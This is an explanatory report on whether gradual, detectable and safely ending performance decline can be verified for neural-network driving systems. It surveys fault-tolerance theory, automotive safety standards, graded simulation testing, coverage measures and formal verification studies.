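# Can graceful degradation be verified for learned driving systems?

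## What graceful degradation means and why learned driving systems put it in doubt

Graceful degradation is a system's ability to lose performance gradually, rather than fail suddenly, when its parts wear out or conditions get worse. For example, a building's lifts might run slower on emergency power instead of stopping. In a car that drives itself or takes over part of the driving, the system must also detect the decline in time, and the trip must end in a safe state.

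Many driver-assistance and self-driving systems now depend on neural networks. A driving system is learned if a model trained on data handles its perception (finding lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data), planning or control. Such a system may cope with light fog and slightly thicker fog, then miss a lorry when the fog thickens a little more. This is a sudden failure, a large loss of performance after a small change in conditions. Engineers disagree about whether any test, proof or architecture can rule out sudden failures before the car goes on the road.

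### Origins in fault-tolerant engineering

Fault-tolerant engineering assumes that components break, so designers add spare parts or default behaviours to keep one failure from disabling the whole machine. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) models each component as either working or failed, so a system of n components has 2ⁿ possible configurations. Each configuration has a utility, meaning its benefit to users, and a system degrades gracefully if component failures reduce that utility gradually. The paper's first measure of this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of configurations with utility above zero, divided by n. It is 0 for a "brittle" system, in which any single failure is fatal, and 1 for a system that stays useful as long as any component works.

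Their worked example was a lift. Its drive controller normally uses information from a dispatcher component about which floors have passengers waiting. If the dispatcher fails, the controller stops the lift at every floor, which is slow but still gets people where they are going.

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, tied the idea to written specifications arranged in a lattice, an ordered family in which stronger constraints give a more restrictive specification. When a program can no longer meet the strongest constraints, it falls back to a weaker specification written in advance. Meyer (1982), in *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability*, argued that once performance can degrade, an evaluation has to treat performance and reliability together, so it should determine the probability of each level of performance. The correctness of any fault-tolerant system depends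 on its failure model, the assumptions about how many things break at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation via versions*, pointed out that these assumptions sometimes fail in practice and proposed graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance for those cases.

Shelton and Koopman assumed that a failed component stops sending output, so the rest of the system can detect the failure. Their model leaves out components that keep sending output in the right format but with the wrong content. This matters a great deal for cars because neural networks mainly fail this way. A camera network that misses a pedestrian in glare still outputs its list of objects on schedule, without the pedestrian.

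### What a car does after something goes wrong

Automotive engineers classify responses to a fault as fail-operational, fail-degraded or fail-safe. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that many publications on automated driving used these labels without defining them, and that the main standards did not define them either. Its definitions start from the safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, and separate what a system does (its functionality) from how well it does it (its performance).

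Stolte and colleagues illustrate the labels with a steering system that has no mechanical link to the steering wheel and uses two electric motors to turn the wheels. If motor A develops a fault and goes limp, but motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational, meaning it keeps working at full performance. If motor B can supply only part of that torque, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Motor A itself is fail-safe, because it has stopped working and is in a defined, harmless condition. The same event thus gets different labels at different levels of the car. Each label also holds only for a particular combination of faults, and a single uncovered combination invalidates a label given to the whole system. They call knowing all the combinations "challenging to say the least".

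Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, call an element degraded when it performs less well but still functions, and failed when it no longer functions. For the steering and drive of their simulated research vehicle, they measure degradation as the fraction of steering angle, steering rate or wheel torque that remains, from 0 to 1.

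All these definitions concern faults, and Stolte and colleagues assume that the system has been sufficiently specified and its technological limits completely considered. But a learned driving system can go wrong with every part intact. The standard ISO 21448 covers such cases and uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance on the road that exposes a weakness in an intact system. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a printed patch, designed to mislead a network, that makes a sign detector miss a stop sign, so that the car may drive on into the junction. For such systems, performance has to be measured against the severity of a condition, such as fog density or the amount of noise in the camera image, rather than the number of failed components.

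A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including roads, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic. When the car leaves that domain, or the main system can no longer drive for some other reason, a fallback has to take over. The fallback may be a person, a simpler controller or a stopping manoeuvre, depending on the level of automation as defined by SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3 the driver may attend to something else but has to take over on request. From Level 4 upwards designers cannot count on a driver, so the vehicle has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping in its lane or at the side of the road.

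A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot complete its trip. Despite its name, the condition may not be a safe state, because the remaining risk may still be higher than anyone would accept, as Stolte and colleagues observe. Whether a car that has pulled over is safe depends partly on how other road users respond to it.

### Three claims in one

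"This car degrades gracefully" contains three claims, and evidence for one provides little support for the other two. The division into three is this report's own.

1. The decline is gradual. Let s be the severity of one kind of condition and P(s) the performance at that severity. Then P(s) − P(s + d) stays below a stated bound B for every severity s in the range and every step d up to a stated small size.
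2. The system notices the decline in time. A runtime monitor, a component that judges during the drive whether the driving system can still be relied on, raises the alarm while the fallback still has room to act.
3. The trip ends in a safe state. The reduced mode or the stop that follows the alarm does not itself pose an unreasonable risk.

Plotting P against s gives a degradation curve, and the first claim is that this curve has no sudden drops. The claim depends on both the size of the step and the loss allowed per step. If one step spans the range from clear air to thick fog, the bound does not show where in between the loss occurs. Even if the step is small, a limit of two percentage points per step still allows a detector to go from finding everything to finding nothing in fifty steps. A gradual decline that nobody notices can eventually be as bad as a sudden one, so the second claim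 is needed as well. Tesla's degradation detection, which detects when camera visibility is poor, is an example of such a monitor in cars already on the road.

P is normally an average over many images or drives, so it can change smoothly even when performance on an individual case drops abruptly. From one fog density to the next, the detection rate over ten thousand pedestrians can fall by a single percentage point while the network goes from confidently detecting one particular pedestrian to not detecting them at all. A bound on the average therefore gives little information about any one encounter, unless the tester also looks at which cases were lost.

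### Why a trained network may not decline gradually

Engineers are used to parts that wear out gradually, like brake pads. A mechanic can measure how much of a pad is left, and physics gives reason to expect a 5 mm pad to behave much like a 4 mm or 6 mm one, so measurements at a few thicknesses cover those in between. Brakes can also fail abruptly, for instance when a hydraulic line bursts, but these failures are familiar, and carmakers split the hydraulic circuit in two so that a leak in one half leaves the other working.

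A trained network poses a problem even before testing, because there is little to check it against. An ordinary component has a written functional specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That set is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan, and nobody knows how to define in general terms what makes an image contain a car. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness: an input between two training examples should produce a response between the two correct answers. This is close to the first claim, except that here the developers assume it and nobody has shown it. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks can reach the same training score and still have quite different hidden weaknesses,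 so a good score does not show which weaknesses a network has.

Even the assumption of smoothness does not help with out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. A network may process them using patterns that happened to work in training. The National Academies mention a classifier that relied heavily on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs. Relying on snow does no harm on familiar pictures, so an ordinary test set drawn from the same pictures would not expose the problem.

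In his survey of machine-learning research, *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, Dymond (2021) notes that outside machine learning, graceful degradation refers to resilience when parts of a system stop working. Within machine learning, he takes it to mean making the best of the drop in performance as data move further from the training distribution. He sees the real problem as the way networks err, not the errors themselves, because networks are often highly confident when they are wrong. This is partly because a classifier's last step usually turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one across a fixed list of classes. An object that belongs to none of the classes is still given these numbers, and one of them may be large.

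Dymond divides the remedies into passive and active ones. In a passive approach, the model stays unchanged and either reports its uncertainty, tries to identify a class it has never seen from a description, or gives a coarser answer. His example is a drone surveying a disaster area that can report flooding but cannot tell what kind of land is under the water. For a car, the equivalent would be "large object in the lane", which would often be enough to justify braking. In an active approach, engineers retrain the model on the new data. This makes verification in advance difficult, because the retrained network is no longer the one they examined. The survey covers vision models rather than vehicles, so it addresses gradual decline and how to detect it, but has little on where the car ends up.

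Small changes to an ordinary input can also flip the output. Abrecht and colleagues use the term brittleness for cases where a change that preserves the local meaning of an image causes a large change in the prediction. In one case they cite, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey and the network then detected a person. Deliberate attacks, lighting, weather and sensor noise can all produce this effect. In a short stretch of video where almost nothing changes, a brittle network may detect an object in some frames and miss it in others, or its confidence may swing widely, which makes it harder for the tracking component to determine whether something is there.

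That account first circulated in 2023 and is now partly out of date. It covers perception networks that process each input independently and leaves out the feedback between a car's actions and what its sensors pick up next. A model that carries information from frame to frame may well flicker less. The account also describes a weakness without giving a rate for it, so it shows only that the weakness may break the first claim. Measured degradation curves are needed to establish how often the performance of driving networks drops abruptly.

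### A smooth decline can still end in a crash

Simple arithmetic shows why the outcome on the road can change abruptly at a threshold even if perception declines smoothly.

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. After detecting the obstacle, the system takes 0.5 s to apply the brakes, and in that time the car covers 10 m. It then slows at 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a, here 400/12 or 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m in all. If the system detects the obstacle at a shorter distance D, the car hits it at √(400 − 12(D − 10)) m/s.

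| Detection distance | Speed at impact | Share of the original kinetic energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | no impact, stops 1.7 m short | 0% |
| 43 m | 2.0 m/s | 1% |
| 40 m | 6.3 m/s | 10% |
| 35 m | 10.0 m/s | 25% |
| 30 m | 12.6 m/s | 40% |

If each step of fog density reduces the detector's range by 5 m, from 45 m to 40 m and then 35 m, perception declines linearly but the outcome does not. The car stops without contact at 45 m, collides at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) at 40 m, and collides at 10 m/s at 35 m. Impact speed rises fastest just below the 43.3 m needed to stop, where the first metre of lost range adds about 3.5 m/s and the second adds only another 1.4 m/s.

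Whether this counts as a gradual decline depends on what is plotted. A plot of whether the car crashes has a single step at the threshold. Impact speed rises steeply just past the threshold and then more slowly. Impact energy rises linearly from the threshold, by 15% of the original energy for every 5 m lost. The brake command should change abruptly, since a car 40 m from an obstacle should not brake gently just to smooth the change from cruising. Anyone who claims that a system degrades gracefully therefore has to say whether perception, control output or crash outcome is meant to change gradually and, for crash outcome, by which measure.

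The same numbers illustrate why the other two claims matter. A car that detects that its detection range has shrunk to 35 m can slow to 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) and again be able to stop in time, without any improvement to the network. The National Academies recommend a similar response when a vision system cannot identify something 100 m ahead, which is to slow down, move closer and look again. This works only if the car detects the loss of range before it reaches the obstacle.

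### What there is to verify, and four views on how

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirement, while validation checks that a system meeting that requirement is fit for its purpose. The car in the example passes verification against the requirement "detection distance falls by no more than 5 m per step of fog density", but at 72 km/h it still hits the obstacle. The requirement was wrong for that speed, and more testing against it would not have revealed the problem.

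People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what could count as evidence. Supporters of graded testing hold that running a system through finely spaced severities of fog, glare or noise can show that its performance falls gradually. Supporters of mathematical proof want to cover the gaps between test points by proving that the output cannot change abruptly for any input in a defined set. Some engineers would verify the runtime monitor and the fallback instead of the network, because they think these simpler components can keep the car safe whatever the network does. Sceptics doubt that any evidence gathered before deployment is enough, and they can point to the National Academies' finding that nobody can check beforehand whether the training data vary in all the ways that road conditions will.

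## The view that graded testing can show a gradual decline

Current mathematical methods for certifying robustness handle only narrow classes of input change and do not scale to large, deep networks, according to the National Academies, so verification has to rely on testing. Supporters of graded testing don't see this as a great loss, because testers can measure the curve that shows whether performance declines gradually. They also need no access to the inside of the network, so a regulator could run the tests on a system whose maker keeps its workings secret.

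### Running the test

The tester divides the operational design domain into conditions, such as rain, low sun or the gap between parked cars, and picks a range of severities for each. The system then drives the same scenario at each severity, with everything else held fixed. It passes if its performance stays above a set minimum at every severity and never drops by more than the allowed amount B from one severity to the next.

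These drives need to be closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it sees next. An open-loop test runs the network on recorded images, which is enough to score an object detector but doesn't show how one late reaction in the rain brings the car closer to the obstacle and leaves less time for the next reaction. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) found that most practitioners run their closed-loop tests in simulation because physical tests are expensive and complicated, and 29.73% of its participants stressed the lack of dynamic simulation.

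In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) work out the method in detail in the driving simulator CARLA. Each of their scenario families varies one factor, such as the width of the corridor between two parked cars, which narrows over twelve variants from 3.64 m to nothing. Software measures every variant to within 5 mm and labels it passable or blocked, so the tester knows whether the car should go or stop. For each width, they estimate the probability that the car attempts the gap (commitment) and the probability that it gets through without contact (competence). The width at which either probability crosses one half is a failure boundary. Where commitment is higher than competence, the car still attempts gaps that it can no longer pass cleanly.

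They use two curves because CARLA's usual driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, can reward the wrong behaviour. Between the passable and the blocked widths, the average score of one agent that hit the obstruction in every blocked run fell by 23 points. The three agents that always stopped lost 32 to 38 points. On a degradation curve drawn from this score, the agent that hits parked cars would seem to degrade more gracefully than the ones that stop. (Another agent that never stopped lost 40, so the score doesn't consistently favour either behaviour.)

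One drive per severity is not enough either. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one variant five times with the same traffic settings, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They ran each width three times, which is enough to locate a boundary roughly but not to check a limit of five percentage points per step, because three runs can only give a pass rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true pass rates are near 90%, measuring the difference between two severities to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 277 runs at each severity.

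The severity scale needs checking too. *GSRAIN* (2026) tests UniAD, a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path, in clear weather and at three simulated rainfall intensities. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) addresses how far artificial rain of a given nominal intensity can substitute for natural rain. If the two don't match, the curve may have the right shape but show the drop at the wrong rainfall intensity. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses four levels from easy to extreme, which differ in traffic density, lighting and the aggressiveness of other road users. A drop between two of these levels can't be traced to one factor, and there is no obvious way to define a level halfway between them.

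Real cars are slower to test, and real weather does not worsen in even steps. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports 298 tests on the model alone, 298 with hardware in the loop and 119 on a vehicle. Another 30 tests examined a retrained model, including drives with mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare. Completing over 48 hours of real driving took several months because the team wanted varied weather. Graded testing therefore relies mostly on simulation, and a smaller number of physical tests are used to check it.

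### Counting coverage

A curve for every chosen condition is of little use if the tester chose the wrong conditions. The University of York's safety assurance guide, *Verification of the learned model*, says the central question for any test of a learned model is whether the test data has sufficient coverage, and it requires that data to be separate from the training data. Because nobody can list every driving situation, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets the goal of covering all the essential scenarios in the design, and notes that conventional testing must do the same.

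Scenario coverage is the most direct count. The tester lists the parameters of a scenario, such as the speed and distance of the car ahead, divides each range into intervals and counts how many intervals the tests reach. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) separates two measures for scenarios taken from recorded driving. One is the share of the relevant details in the operational design domain that the scenarios contain. The other is the same share for the recordings, so it can be high even if nobody recorded in snow. The paper leaves open how much coverage is enough, since 100% is not always practical, and how well the domain as defined matches the conditions that cars meet.

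Combinations are harder to cover than single parameters. Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of levels of any k factors appear in at least one test. With k = 2, any two factors have 25 pairs of levels, and each test contains only one of them, so the suite needs at least 25 tests.

| What the suite must contain | Number of such combinations | Tests needed, at least |
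|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every set of four | 131,250 | 625 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Twenty-five tests would be enough for up to six factors at five levels each. Ten factors would need a few more, at most 45 with known constructions.

Suppose a camera network misses a white lorry only when the sun is low and the road is wet. A suite that covers all pairs might contain a white lorry in low sun on a dry road, a white lorry on a wet road at noon, and a dark car in low sun on a wet road. These tests cover every pair of the three conditions, but the system passes them all and the failure is not detected. Each test contains 120 triples, so 45 tests contain at most 5,400 of the 15,000, or 36%. The suite is therefore more likely than not to miss a failure that needs three particular levels together, unless the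 tester has some reason to include that combination.

*ComOpT* (2021) applied the method to Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, leaving out impossible combinations. It found situations in which the simulated car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study that went beyond pairs and covered all triples for lane changes.

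A suite of this kind doesn't produce degradation curves, though, because two of its tests usually differ in many factors at once. Sweeps produce curves, but only along the lines the tester picks. A tester can combine the two by starting from each of the 45 tests and sweeping all ten factors, which takes 45 + 45 × 10 × 4 = 1,845 scenarios. At 277 runs each, that is about half a million runs. If a run lasts one minute, a thousand simulators in parallel can finish them in under nine hours. A large developer could therefore repeat the whole exercise after every software update, which is probably the strongest practical argument for graded testing.

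### Coverage inside the network

Software testers have long tracked which lines of code their tests execute, because an unexecuted line may hide a bug. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. On a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, three networks reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. Later versions are stricter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

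The evidence against using basic neuron coverage as a sign of safety is fairly strong. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% coverage, and its own tests found more corner cases after coverage was complete. The contrast with the digit networks suggests that coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its result in its title. A single activation covers a neuron, whatever the other neurons are doing, so the measure has a worse form of the weakness found in pairwise suites. Neuron coverage also has no severity axis, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that performance declines gradually.

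### What the standards add

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) is the standard for weaknesses in a system where nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Testing is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a test reveals that low sun on a wet road hides white lorries, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The engineers can then improve the system, restrict its use (by excluding low sun, for instance) or have it hand over control. If a new test shows that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1 or drops out of the operational design domain. The ISO standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and both end with an evaluation of the remaining risk.

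Severity sweeps mainly cover area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, because the tester has to name a factor before varying it. Combinatorial suites can reach into area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, but only for combinations of factors that someone has listed. Developers also drive long distances on public roads to look for unknown scenarios, and they can use search methods to steer simulations towards rare failures. Nobody knows how large area 3 is, so an empty list of open problems may mean either that the system is safe or that the search was poor.

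The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 21448 and the fault standard ISO 26262 to machine learning. It adds a model of how errors arise in learned components, guidance on managing datasets, and a verification strategy that includes virtual and physical tests. It also provides for revalidation after retraining, when testers would have to measure the degradation curves again. ISO lists the December 2024 first edition as current but due for revision.

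UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard from the US body UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, still current in mid-2026, added autonomous lorries. The standard centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. For machine learning, its scope includes the effects of biased or incomplete training and test data. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient on their own for Levels 3 to 5 and uses UL 4600 to help fill the gap.

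Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL gives a value for B. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that the range of uses and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, and UL sets no pass/fail criteria. A developer who relies on graded tests therefore has to choose the factors, the steps and the allowed drop, and defend those choices in the safety case.

### The gaps between test points

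Critics object that a finite grid gives no information about the conditions between its points. A detector may find 95% of pedestrians at one fog density and 93% at the next, and still fail badly at some density in between. No number of grid points can logically rule this out.

Testers respond by stating an assumption about performance between tested conditions and then testing it. The most useful assumption is that performance never improves as the condition gets worse. If that holds, the detection rate between the two fog densities stays between 93% and 95%, so it can't drop by more than two points there. Where performance drops by a large amount between two tested conditions, the tester repeatedly halves the interval containing the drop. Ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width, and if most of the loss still occurs within it, the tester has found a sudden failure.

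Bulat and colleagues similarly add variants where they expect behaviour to change. They also fit an S-shaped curve to mixed results, which assumes a smooth change in one direction.

To test the assumption, the tester can pick severities at random between the grid points, predict the performance there and compare the predictions with the results. This method detects wide bands of poor performance more easily than narrow ones. If a band takes up 1% of the range, 100 random checks will miss it 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. That is respectable for one factor. With ten factors, however, halving every step raises the number of levels from five to nine and the number of combinations from 9.8 million to about 3.5 billion. Testers can therefore refine the grid only near drops they have already seen, so they won't add tests where a narrow failure lies between two good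 results.

The assumption can also be false. One of the agents that Bulat and colleagues tested would not pass roadside clutter that stayed outside its lane, yet it drove past the deepest intrusion cleanly every time. Some factors, such as the type of object, also have no order, so a tester cannot add a finer step halfway between a vending machine and a waste bin. The same agent sometimes would not pass a vending machine or a plastic chair at the roadside, but it passed twelve other objects in the same position without trouble.

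## The view that mathematical proof can rule out sudden failure

A proof would cover every fog density between two tested ones, with no need to assume how the system behaves there. A trained network is a very long formula with known weights, so a verifier can calculate its possible outputs over a whole set of inputs. Unlike graded testing, this requires access to the weights and a mathematical description of the input set, and most of the difficulty is in producing that description.

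### What a verifier calculates

A verifier takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a property, such as "the steering command stays between −0.1 and 0.1". It tries to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates the property), or stop without an answer.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows its weakness with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds these two results. The interval method concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. But the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The method overestimates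 the range because it does not account for both intermediate values depending on the same inputs, and such errors build up in deep networks. A family of methods called CROWN instead carries linear formulas in the original inputs through the layers, which gives the exact range in this example.

Both methods can calculate a range that is too wide but never one that is too narrow, so they err only on the safe side. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into pieces and bound each one separately, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

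A Lipschitz bound is broader because it covers every starting input. It holds with constant L if the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. A small enough L would rule out sudden jumps in the output, but for camera images L is rarely small enough. If an image consists of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and noise shifts each of them by 0.01, the change in the Euclidean norm is √(100,000 × 0.01²), or 3.16. With L = 1, the steering command could change by up to 3.16. The whole steering range, from −1 to 1, is only 2 wide, so the bound does not rule out a swing from full left to full right caused by noise that a person would hardly see.

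Training the network to have a smaller L also limits how strongly it can respond to a real hazard. To keep this noise from moving a command by more than 0.1, L must be no more than 0.032. A distant pedestrian who changes 100 pixel values by 0.5 each produces a change of norm 5, so the same network could move its brake command by at most 0.16 when the pedestrian appears. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still regard tight, scalable verification against Euclidean changes as an open challenge. Before their method, such verification worked only for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

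### Turning fog into a single number

Fog changes pixel values much more than noise does. If it changes each of the 100,000 values by 0.2, the change has norm 63. The set of all images within 63 of the clear one contains the foggy road, but it also contains the clear road with a lorry erased. If the lorry covers 10,000 values and differs from its background by 0.5, erasing it is a change of norm only 50. A good driving network should respond differently when the lorry is there, so a proof that it gives the same output across the whole set is neither possible nor desirable.

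Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use a much narrower set. They rendered each view of the road twice from the same camera position in CARLA, once clear and once in fog, and blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier now has one unknown number per view instead of thousands. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds the steering on each.

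The team applied this to four small steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, on a highway and an urban arterial road at a constant 20 mph. For each road, one network was trained only on clear conditions and the other also on fog, night and low sun. The simulated car had 0.668 m of room on either side in its lane, and the team used this to calculate the largest sustained steering error it could tolerate. A network passed if its average deviation from its own clear-weather steering stayed within that limit, even when s differed at every camera position.

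The verdicts agreed with simulated highway drives in all six combinations of network and bad condition. The team had fitted one constant in the limit to highway drives, but moderate changes to that constant did not change the verdicts.

On the arterial road, the calculated deviation for the network trained only in clear conditions was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun. It peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 at s = 0.60 in low sun. The network would have passed in both conditions if only the end points had been checked. Ghalan and colleagues think these peaks explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The peaks can't be the whole explanation, because the failed laps took place at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the limit. Errors may have grown as the car drifted away from the recorded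 camera positions, and the calculation doesn't model that drift. The team has left drives at intermediate strengths for later.

The verifier also did not certify the other arterial network in fog or at night, although the car stayed in its lane in both. No single value of s exceeded the limit, but values that changed along the road did. The network passed the check in low sun, but on the road the car used all 0.668 m of its room.

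A blend of a clear image and a foggy one also differs from an image of thinner fog. In the standard formula for fog, contrast falls exponentially with density, so an object that keeps 1% of its contrast in full fog keeps 10% at half the density. In a half-and-half blend, it keeps about 50%. The proof covers every blend of the two images, but those blends may not include any real fog of intermediate density. The team tried an analytic fog formula but dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to CARLA's fog.

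### Following the car over time

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points out that a proof about a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole system stays safe over time. An open-loop test has the same limitation.

Reachability analysis instead follows the closed loop of controller and physics. It starts with a set of possible states, such as all speeds from 19 to 21 m/s and all gaps to the car ahead from 40 to 50 m. It calculates a set that contains every state the loop can produce one time step later, then repeats from that set. If no set contains a collision, the car cannot crash within the period covered. The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, so a collision in one of them does not prove that the car can crash.

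Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran their tool on 12 standard problems. It certified six of the eight systems that had the required property, including an adaptive cruise control with six state variables, which it verified over 50 time steps in half a second. It could not determine whether the property held for a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four. They say the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

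### A car controller checked against a proved model

A calculation that covers 50 time steps does not establish what happens at the 51st. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) avoids this limit by first proving which actions are safe for a trip of any length, then checking a network against that result.

The model has two cars on one straight lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any rate within physical limits. The controlled car observes it at least once every T seconds and can always brake at some minimum rate. When the controlled car is behind, an action is safe if both cars could still stop without touching, even if the front car brakes as hard as possible and the rear car brakes only at its minimum rate. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car's minimum rate is 4 m/s². They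 need 25 m and 50 m to stop, so the rear car must begin braking while the gap between them is still more than 25 m. The condition also adds the distance the rear car may cover before its next decision.

The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car whose controller obeys this condition never hits the car in front, whatever the speed limit, reaction time and braking rates. They proved a matching result for when the other car is behind.

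They used the first proof to derive a formula that links the network's inputs (the positions and speeds of the cars) to the actions it may choose. Their verifier, NCubeV, checks whether the network's choice violates the formula in any state where a crash is still avoidable. If there is no such state, the proof of safety extends to the network.

The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. The specification said that braking always slowed the car, but in the simulator braking lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s responded to a brake command by accelerating to 15 m/s. The team therefore trained a new network that directly controlled whether the car braked, held its speed or accelerated.

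For this network and two cars, NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions after 3.6 hours. The team ran simulations from sample points in these regions and got 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. In a separate test behind a hard-braking car, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Cars in the simulator's ordinary traffic seldom brake hard, so the network's training had rarely included this situation.

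The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, because NCubeV's running time grows exponentially with network size. During training, a car began an emergency stop with 15% probability at each decision. The team also fixed the braking rate at 5 m/s² to simplify the task. This network then completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours when it checked the network for two to five cars. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. In 221 cases even an emergency stop ended in a crash, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these 221 crashes, but nearly all of the network's own crashes remained with finer steps.

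The team proved the rules of safe driving for two cars in one lane, but did not prove either network safe for any number of cars. The check with up to five cars also assumed that each additional car was faster than the one behind it. In simulation, the first network had no crashes after the team added a runtime monitor that overrode its unsafe actions.

This is still a strong argument for proof over testing. A thousand clean runs would normally support a claim that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, but only for starting conditions like those sampled, and the verifier found thousands of crashes elsewhere. The number of regions doesn't show how often a car would enter one, so the drop from 14,917 to 11,059 doesn't show that crashes became a quarter less likely.

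### Parking and taxiing

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the verifier Marabou to an agent that parks a simulated Audi using 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals. They took three risky moments from successful parking runs and defined two dangerous commands for each, such as near-full throttle with a sharp turn towards a parked car. Marabou showed that the agent would not issue any of the six commands at those moments. But each check covered a single recorded input, so running the network once on that input would have given much the same information. For noisy lidar, the team drew 1,000 samples per noise level, which is testing rather than proof. They left verification over ranges of inputs to future work.

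In the noise tests, dangerous commands almost always became more common as noise increased, then less common because the agent increasingly stayed still. This contradicts the assumption testers use to fill the gaps in a grid, that performance never improves as conditions get worse.

TaxiNet, a controller that steers a small aircraft along a runway, shows a similar pattern. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) worked backwards to find the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. They did this for morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies.

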